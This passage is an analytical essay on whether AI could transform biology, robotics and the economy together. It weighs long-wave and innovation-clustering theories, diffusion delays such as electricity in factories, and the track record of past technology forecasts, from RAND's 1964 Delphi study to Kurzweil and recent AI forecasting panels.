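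Some of these advances coincided by chance. Edison tested a long-lasting light bulb and Benz got an engine to run reliably within about three months of each other in late 1879, but neither needed the other's work. Germ theory also hardly depended on the petrol engine.

This history supports the idea that technologies change together, but slowly. Jersey City started treating its water 26 years after Koch's discovery, although the chemical it used was already on sale as bleach. The delay came from persuading officials and building waterworks, and faster research would not have shortened it much.

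### Theories of long waves

If major inventions regularly came in bursts, a forecaster could ask whether another burst was due. The classic version of this idea comes from the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who in the 1920s found waves of about 50 years in prices and output. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, explains that such waves are hard to confirm because economists have to remove the long-run growth trend before looking for cycles, and their choice of trend can create almost any long cycle. Finding a 50-year wave also requires 100 to 200 years of data. Tests that look for cycles of every length have mostly found fluctuations of all lengths, with no clear peak at 50 years.

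In 1939 Joseph Schumpeter proposed a cause for waves of economic growth. A radical innovation opens a new industry and earns its inventor large profits, which attract many imitators until the profits disappear and growth slows. Later writers took this to mean that unrelated innovations cluster together, but Silverberg points out that Schumpeter never said so, and that in his theory one sufficiently radical innovation could start a wave alone. This matters because a joint forecast needs large changes in separate fields, rather than a large number of imitators in one.

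Gerhard Mensch claimed in 1975 that basic innovations cluster in depressions. He reasoned that companies have little reason to risk money on untested ideas while existing products sell well, but have less to lose when profits collapse. Christopher Freeman and colleagues disputed his evidence and argued that the clusters come at the start of the recovery. AI fits Mensch's theory poorly, since companies developed it during years of high profits and are investing record amounts in it.

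Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions since 1771, each based on a family of related technologies instead of a single invention. One, beginning in 1875, centres on steel and electricity, and another, beginning in 1908, centres on oil, cars and mass production. Robert Gordon treats these two as a single great cluster. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) summarises Perez's argument that each revolution causes a crisis because laws, training and management still suit the old technology, and that once they adapt, investment can follow a stable pattern for 20 to 30 years. None of the five revolutions centres on medicine, so her theory offers a precedent for robots and the economy changing together, but not for biology changing with them.

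### Testing for clusters

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) tested whether basic innovations cluster in time. They merged two earlier lists, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagreed. The resulting yearly counts, from 1764 to 1976, range from zero to eight.

They compared these counts with a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at some average rate. If the expected number in a year is μ, the chance of exactly n innovations is

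P(n) = e^(−μ) × μ^n / n!

Events in a Poisson process sometimes cluster by chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that innovations arrive at random at an average of ten per decade. Over 21 decades, about three would have 14 or more innovations and about three would have six or fewer. A historian might well look for a cause of the busy decades, even though they arose by chance.

If arrivals are random, the variance of the yearly counts equals their average, μ. Clustering makes the variance larger. The average also rose by roughly 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, depending on the list, so the test has to allow for this trend or growth could be mistaken for clustering.

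After allowing for the trend, Silverberg and Verspagen still found more variation than a Poisson process would produce. A negative binomial model fitted better. In this model the underlying rate itself varies at random from year to year, and the variance is

μ + aμ²

where a measures the extra bunching. But they found no regular interval between clusters and no sign that a burst in one year led to more innovations in the next. In an earlier version of *Breaking the Waves*, they concluded that writers who explain long waves by clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

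Using the same data, de Groot and Franses reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They had tried every length from one to 66 years and kept those that fitted best. The 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant. The 61-year cycle looked very strong, with a probability of about one in 10,000 of arising by chance, but that figure isn't adjusted for having tried 66 lengths. It also assumes that the data vary only as much as a Poisson distribution predicts, and Silverberg and Verspagen had already found that they vary more. The data also cover only 213 years, which is about three and a half cycles of that length.

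The 61-year cycle's last peak in the data was in 1941 and its last low point was in 1971, so if the cycle continued, the next low point would come in about 2032. That is in the middle of the decade in which forecasters expect AI to transform biology, robotics and the economy. The cycle is too weak to be serious evidence against these forecasts, but long waves don't support them either.

### How a list can create a cluster

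These tests can be no better than their lists of innovations, which depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a basic innovation. Mensch relied on a 1958 collection of case studies that was never meant to be representative and dealt more with inventions than with their first commercial use. Alfred Kleinknecht combined several lists and counted an innovation once for each list it appeared on, which gave extra weight to famous ones. Recent innovations tend to be missing because nobody yet knows which of them are important.

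A more recent list shows how much the counting rules matter. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, studied how 31 technologies spread, not whether inventions cluster. By their dates, ten of the 31 appeared between 1870 and 1914, and nine appeared between 1965 and 2009, an equally long period. But five of the earlier ten are cars, trucks, tractors, air freight and air travel, which all relied on the internal combustion engine. If these count as one technology, the total falls to six. The later total also falls to six if mobile phones and three generations of mobile network count as one.

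The choice of dates is just as flexible. Electricity belongs to the great cluster if it began with Edison's power stations in 1882, but not if it began with Faraday's experiments in 1831. Similarly, someone who chose the joint forecast's milestones in 2036, after seeing what had happened, could probably find an impressive advance in each of biology, robotics and the economy.

### One technology that changes many industries

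In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg offered a better model of a common cause, the general-purpose technology. Such a technology is useful in most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and makes invention easier or more profitable in the industries that use it. Better electric motors, for example, led engineers to design new machine tools and household appliances. Those products enlarged the market for motors, which gave manufacturers a reason to improve the motors again.

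The process can also stall. Motor makers and toolmakers each earn only part of the benefit that their products bring to the other, so each may invest too little and wait for the other to act.

AI already fits much of this description, since it is spreading to many kinds of work and improving quickly. It could be a stronger common cause of change than electricity was, because it might do some of the inventing in other fields, while electric motors only gave human inventors something new to use.

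Even so, the effects of a common cause can arrive decades apart. Electricity lit city streets and offices in the 1880s, transformed factories in the 1920s and reached most American farms only in the 1940s. Computers followed a similar course. Silverberg reports a study with Doris Lehnert in which the rate of innovation had essentially no correlation with productivity growth at the time but predicted it well 20 to 30 years later. If the same delay applied to the breakthroughs of 2026, their main effect on productivity growth would come between 2046 and 2056.

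### Why factories took forty years to benefit

The economic historian Paul David explained why electricity was slow to raise productivity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried its motion down to the machines. Owners had to arrange the machines by how much power each needed rather than by the order of the work. They built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

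At first, most factory owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory, stop one without stopping the others, and use lighter single-storey buildings.

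All this required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to abandon old ones that still made money. Architects and engineers also had to learn to design the new ones, and electricity had to become cheaper. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half in 1919. In the 1920s, productivity growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher than in the previous decade. David found that the spread of motors could account for about half of that increase.

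David wanted to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and productivity growth did pick up in the 1990s. His account is good evidence that companies can own a superior technology for decades before they organise work around it. Much of the delay he described came from how long brick buildings last, so his account is weaker evidence about how long other technologies will take.

### Measured delays

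Electricity might have been unusually slow to spread, but *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. This is the delay before a technology arrives in a country, not before most people there use it. Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival date from the shape of the growth curve, since use rises steeply at first and then more slowly.

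Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. The table gives some of their results.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay in years | Delay in the fastest tenth of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 or less |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 or less |
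| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 or less |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 or less |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 or less |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 or less |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 or less |

Delays have shortened by about 1.1 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented, or by two-thirds over a century. Poorer countries are also catching up faster. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

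Some of the apparent acceleration comes from limits of the data. Data ending in 2023 cannot include a delay of more than 22 years for a technology invented in 2001, and a recent invention that has hardly spread is unlikely to be on the list. The newest entries are also the easiest to adopt. Fourth-generation mobile networks took two years to arrive on average, but they were an upgrade to a service that phone companies already sold.

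WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) suggests that solar power and electric cars spread slowly, despite being fairly recent, because they needed new infrastructure. Solar power took more than half a century to reach even 1 per cent of its market, and nuclear power took 20 years in France, where it spread unusually fast. Technologies that use existing infrastructure spread quickly. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days because the internet was already there. Regulation can also slow a technology's spread. Genetically modified crops, for example, take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to approval. If the same pattern holds for AI, software will spread much faster than robots or new treatments.

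### The case for decades

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly, arguing that its transformative effects will take decades. They distinguish AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the adoption of those products. Researchers can improve a method in months, but a hospital or bank still has to find out where a product fails, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

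The argument does not depend on AI progress being slow. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned that anyone persuaded by that disappointment might have misunderstood the essay. AI's success in mathematics in 2026 doesn't refute the argument either, because proving a theorem doesn't require companies to reorganise.

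Programming is a harder test, because AI is very good at it and few regulations stand in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compare knowledge work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. They argue that AI speeds up only the middle layer, and predict that better AI alone will not remove the need for people in the other two.

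Narayanan and Kapoor's description fits the AI of late 2026, which writes most of the code at leading companies but is still bad at choosing what research to do. Their prediction goes further than the evidence. AI with better judgement could take over decisions that people make only because current AI has poor judgement, but it may not take over those that people make because customers and courts want a person to be accountable, however good it gets. Their case is strongest for work where accountability is the reason, and nobody has measured how much of the economy that is.

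The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects even longer delays. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Successful software then takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer. Brooks first attended a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. In 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 driverless vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

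Brooks says that technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as electrification, air transport and shipping containers, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so. Brooks has practical experience of deploying technology, having founded a company that put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, but gives no measurements to support the 50-year figure. American factories made their large gains from electricity in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened and much less than 40 years after large-scale use began. Fifty years therefore looks too long for electrification, though the true figure is still several times the decade that the joint forecast allows.

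### Would AI workers spread faster than motors?

Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like skilled labourers arriving in a country than like cars or trains. A company doesn't have to rebuild its offices to hire someone. An AI able to do a whole job could use the same files and messages as a person, ask colleagues how things are done, and learn from its mistakes. Unlike an electric motor, it could also help to plan any reorganisation.

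This reply is stronger because AI could cut a larger cost than electric motors did. Power was only a few per cent of a typical factory's costs, so an owner who swapped a steam engine for a motor and changed nothing else saved very little. Wages are the largest cost in most businesses, so a company that replaced workers with much cheaper AI would save a lot before it reorganised anything. Competitors would then have to follow quickly or lose customers.

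The comparison with new employees works best for AI that can do an entire job. If AI does only the middle of a job, the company still has to redesign the work around it, as with motors. The comparison also suits remote work better than physical work, because someone has to build a robot before a company can use it. Even for software, a company that could suddenly afford ten times as many staff would need new ways to assign work and check the results.

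The measured trend gives a rough idea of how much faster adoption might be. Electricity took 43 years to reach half of American homes. If the time to reach half of homes shrank as quickly as the delay before a technology's arrival, a household technology invented 140 years later, in 2022, would need only about nine years. But the trend has been slower in rich countries, at about 0.7 per cent a year, and at that rate the technology would need about 17 years. A household robot that first worked well in 2030 would reach half of homes in about 2038 on the faster trend and 2046 on the slower one.

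Both dates may be too early, because Fink and colleagues found no comparable acceleration in how intensively rich countries use a technology once it has arrived.

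## How earlier forecasts of broad technological change turned out

Experts have been forecasting changes in several fields at once since at least the 1960s, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Their forecasts about computing have been the most accurate. They have usually expected changes in medicine, robotics and space travel too soon, but in the past few years advances in AI have come sooner than they expected.

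### RAND's experts in 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gathered forecasts from 82 experts, half of them RAND staff or consultants, in six panels on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. The study used the Delphi method, with four rounds of questions. Each expert estimated the year by which an event had a 50% chance of having happened, saw a summary of the other answers, and could then revise the estimate.

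Gordon and Helmer combined the median dates into descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000. By 1984, surgeons would routinely transplant organs, machines would translate languages, and people would have flown past Mars and Venus and built a permanent base on the Moon. By 2000, doctors would be able to immunise people against bacterial and viral diseases in general. Fusion would supply power, robots would do menial jobs, and astronauts would have landed on Mars.

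Transplants did become common, and a global satellite network was complete within about a year of the median forecast of 1968. But nobody has travelled to Mars or lived on the Moon, and there is still no fusion power station or general vaccine. Even for population, which changes slowly, the experts' median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion, about a billion too low.

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short look back for RAND, lists automated translation among the predictions that came true. The experts had expected it in the first half of the 1970s, but machine translation good enough for everyday use arrived roughly 40 years later, a delay that would make a ten-year forecast a failure.

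The experts' agreement was a poor guide to their accuracy. The space panel agreed most closely about the next 15 years, probably because its members knew the official timetable, but the American government then cut the space programme. In the science panel, the median date for widespread use of drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds and the panel's membership had partly changed, so it is hard to know how much the experts had learned.

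The descriptions of 1984 and 2000 also made it easy to commit the conjunction fallacy. An event with a median date of 1984 had only an even chance of happening by then, and a coherent description of life in that year would be accurate only if many such events had all happened.

### A hundred innovations by 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to judge the list.

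Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the five-point scale used to score the forecasts. Judges gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good prediction that had come true, a 3 to something that might still happen, a 4 to a mistake, and a 5 to a prediction that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed. The futurist Andy Hines scored the list separately and found that 49 per cent had clearly happened and another 25 per cent had come close.

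About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, and no other field did better than about 50 per cent. The judges gave their best scores to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite television and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, missile defence and digging with nuclear explosives.

This contrast is less conclusive than it looks. Albright divided the 100 forecasts into nine fields, an average of about 11 each. If every field had exactly 11 forecasts, and each forecast had a 45 per cent chance of being right, nine or more would come true in at least one field about one time in eight by chance.

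But Albright has a good explanation for the contrast. In 1967 computing was already getting more powerful and steadily cheaper, so a forecaster could extend those trends. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most. But they found the same for robots, which doesn't fit a simple division between information and physical things, and they could not explain either result from their data.

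The forecasts that Fye and colleagues studied predicted events too late as often as too early. This can be consistent with the long list of things that never arrived, because nobody can calculate a timing error until the event happens, so a measure of timing errors would leave out the worst cases of optimism. They also found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would.

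Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of their main list of innovations. They may have meant only that each item had a good chance, but Muehlhauser infers that they gave each one a chance of more than 83 per cent, because they gave odds of up to five to one in favour for a second list of "less likely" innovations. About half as many items on the main list came true as that would imply.

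Japan's government has run a large Delphi survey about every five years since 1970, and the trend in its accuracy depends on whether partly correct forecasts count. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, reports that 64 per cent of the topics in the first survey had come at least partly true after about 20 years, compared with 68 per cent of those in the fifth. The share that had come fully true fell from 28 per cent in the first survey to 10 per cent in the fifth.

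### Enhancement goals and tipping points

In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report sponsored by two American government agencies. The contributors argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science would merge as scientists learned to control matter at the scale of molecules. The report is probably the closest precedent for the joint forecast, because its contributors expected progress in one field to speed up progress in the others.

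Roco and Bainbridge hoped that within 10 to 20 years, fast links between brains and machines would transform factory work, wearable sensors would keep people informed about their health and surroundings, and human bodies would better resist ageing. By 2022 millions of people owned watches that monitored their hearts, but only a few dozen had received brain implants that let them control a computer, and no treatment slowed ageing. The watches relied mostly on cheap chips and sensors, and needed little of the expected merger between fields. Roco and Bainbridge were setting goals for research funding, so it would be unfair to treat every missed goal as a failed prediction.

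The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) is easier to score. It reports 816 responses, mainly from executives and experts in information and communications technology, on when 21 "tipping points" would occur. For example, 79 per cent of respondents expected 90 per cent of the world's people to have regular internet access by 2025. Access had risen from 43 per cent to about 74 per cent by then, short of the forecast.

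The table gives two checkable forecasts from each of the three fields in the joint forecast.

| Field | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Doctors can correct some inherited defects by changing genes (Gordon and Helmer) | 2000 | On time: French doctors reported in 2000 that they had treated infants with a severe immune deficiency |
| Biology | First transplant of a 3D-printed liver (World Economic Forum, 76% expected it) | 2025 | Did not happen |
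| Robotics | Robots do many menial jobs (Gordon and Helmer) | 2000 | Mostly did not happen; robots still fail most household tasks in 2026 |
| Robotics | Driverless cars are 10% of cars on American roads (World Economic Forum, 78% expected it) | 2025 | A few thousand cars, about 0.001% |
| Economy | Automation of office and service work displaces a quarter of the workforce (Gordon and Helmer) | Late 1970s | American office employment grew |
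| Economy | Businesses use computers everywhere (Kahn and Wiener) | 2000 | Happened |

Six forecasts are too few to give a success rate, but their errors varied widely in size. Internet access missed its target by less than a fifth, while driverless cars missed theirs by a factor of about 10,000. The gene therapy forecast succeeded in a narrow sense, since the 1964 panel had asked only whether the technique would be feasible. Regulators in Europe and America did not approve gene therapies for inherited diseases until the 2010s.

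Respondents thought an AI on a company's board of directors was the least likely tipping point, with only 45 per cent expecting it by 2025. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board in October 2025. This was partly a publicity exercise, and it required a single decision by one organisation, whereas reaching 10 per cent of cars would have required nearly 30 million vehicles.

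The published dates were also earlier than the respondents as a group expected, because the World Economic Forum left out everyone who answered "never" when it calculated the average year for each tipping point.

### How Kurzweil scored 86 per cent, or 7

Ray Kurzweil, whose dates for human-level AI and longer lives are among the current forecasts, has one of the longest records of any futurist. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", a score of 86 per cent.

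In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. In the main group of nine volunteers, 42 per cent of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. In a second group, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent. The programmer Dan Luu scored a Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's supporters had cited, and found 7 per cent accurate.

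Much of the gap comes from how the predictions were scored. Kurzweil had made his predictions for whole decades, so he counted some as essentially correct if they were only a few years away. He also interpreted his own wording generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their shirts. He had also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and counted cameras and music players as computers.

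Scores also depend on how the scorer divides a paragraph into claims. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true. The passage therefore scored 50 per cent, although the change it predicted did not happen and the true claim only described the limits of that change.

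Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, fared worse. When 34 volunteers rated 105 of them, about a quarter of the ratings were true or weakly true and nearly two-thirds were false or weakly false. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five predictions, all of which they rated false. Most of these were about virtual reality. Computing forecasts can fail badly when they depend on what people want, as with the prediction that artificial touch would be so convincing that people would often prefer it to meeting in person.

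His lifespan forecast is the most relevant to biology. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year every year within a decade. As Luu points out, the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. American life expectancy rose by only about two years between 2001 and 2024. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, and he now gives the early 2030s.

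### Panels that were too cautious about AI

Recent forecasts of AI, by contrast, have mostly underestimated its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists predicted, among other things, how quickly AI would improve. On average, the superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

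The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some physical technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost less to produce than it did, and companies to remove much more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Because the same people made both sets of forecasts at the same time, a general tendency towards optimism or pessimism can't explain the difference.

In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, the experts will have been right that this would probably happen, but they expected it later, giving it only about a 20 per cent chance by 2030.

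A forecast about software tasks went out of date even faster. In April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

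The experts could have forecast more accurately by extending METR's trend in task lengths. At its doubling time of 131 days, task lengths would grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to about 5.8 hours by the end of December. An expert who answered 3.4 hours was in effect expecting the doubling time to lengthen to about seven months. The same trend reaches eight hours in March 2027, while the median expert expected that in 2030. METR's trend is for 50 per cent reliability, so this comparison assumes that task lengths at 80 per cent reliability grow at the same rate.

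The panel has started to raise its ratings of AI's importance by 2040, on the scale where electricity is level 8. Among superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.5 to 7.9. The experts' average rose from 7.9 to 8.1.

Some bold forecasts have also expected change too soon. The events in *AI 2027* have arrived more slowly than in the scenario, and Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about AI. Recent AI progress has fallen between the panels' forecasts and the companies' forecasts, but closer to the companies'. This comparison covers only what AI can do on a computer, because no one has yet been able to score the companies' forecasts of robots or longer lives.

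### Does information technology always arrive early?

According to the economist John Kay, someone who projected the pace of change in 1966 would have expected far more change than occurred in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

AI lagged behind forecasts for half a century, so the record doesn't support a rule that information technology arrives early and physical or biological change arrives late. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within 20 years. RAND's experts expected machines with high IQs by 2000, and Moravec first forecast human-level AI for 2010. Forecasters may have become too cautious in the 2020s partly because earlier optimists had been wrong so often.

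Some physical technologies have also progressed faster than forecast. Energy agencies repeatedly underestimated how fast solar power would grow once factories were mass-producing the panels. Covid-19 vaccines arrived sooner than most experts predicted in early 2020.

Albright's explanation fits these cases better than a division between information and matter. He advises forecasters to look for technologies whose costs fall steadily as they become more capable, because lower costs let more people experiment, and their experiments lower costs further. Chips and solar panels have followed this pattern for decades. Moon bases and fusion power stations have not, because engineers build so few and each one costs so much.

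A steady trend is useful for forecasting only if it measures something close to the outcome being forecast. Kurzweil argued that medicine had become an information technology, since the cost of reading DNA was halving every year. The cost did keep falling, as he predicted, but he was wrong about lifespan because the slow part was finding and testing treatments.

Forecasters could make the same mistake about AI. Falling computing costs are a good reason to expect more drug designs and better software for robots, but a weaker reason to expect successful ageing trials or a billion robots by a given year. The relevant trends for those last two forecasts are trial length, which has been growing, and robot production, which is rising fast but from a very small base.

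### Weaknesses of the record

Nobody can score a forecast fairly if its meaning is unclear. Albright's judges disagreed most about vague items such as new techniques for keeping fit, and the volunteers left more than a tenth of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 undecided. Scores also depend on how hard the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100 per cent, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's unlikely claims. A futurist who correctly predicts surprising events 10 per cent of the time could be more useful than one who only makes obvious predictions and is always right.

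The scores for most of these forecasts are hard to interpret because there is nothing to compare them with. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each of the 100 innovations was, so it is impossible to tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries. People also mostly score famous forecasts, and a futurist may become famous by making exciting predictions, which are less likely to come true.

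The earlier forecasts were all made in a world where people did the research, and this is the most serious limit on using them to judge the joint forecast. Some predictions failed because nobody discovered how to make them work. For example, researchers still do not know how to immunise people against every infection, and millions of AI researchers might have found a way by now. Other predictions failed for lack of money or demand. Engineers could probably have built a Moon base if governments had kept paying, and Kay notes that fully automated shops were feasible but customers did not want them. Albright's judges rated only whether each innovation had arrived, so their scores can't show how many failures faster research would have prevented.
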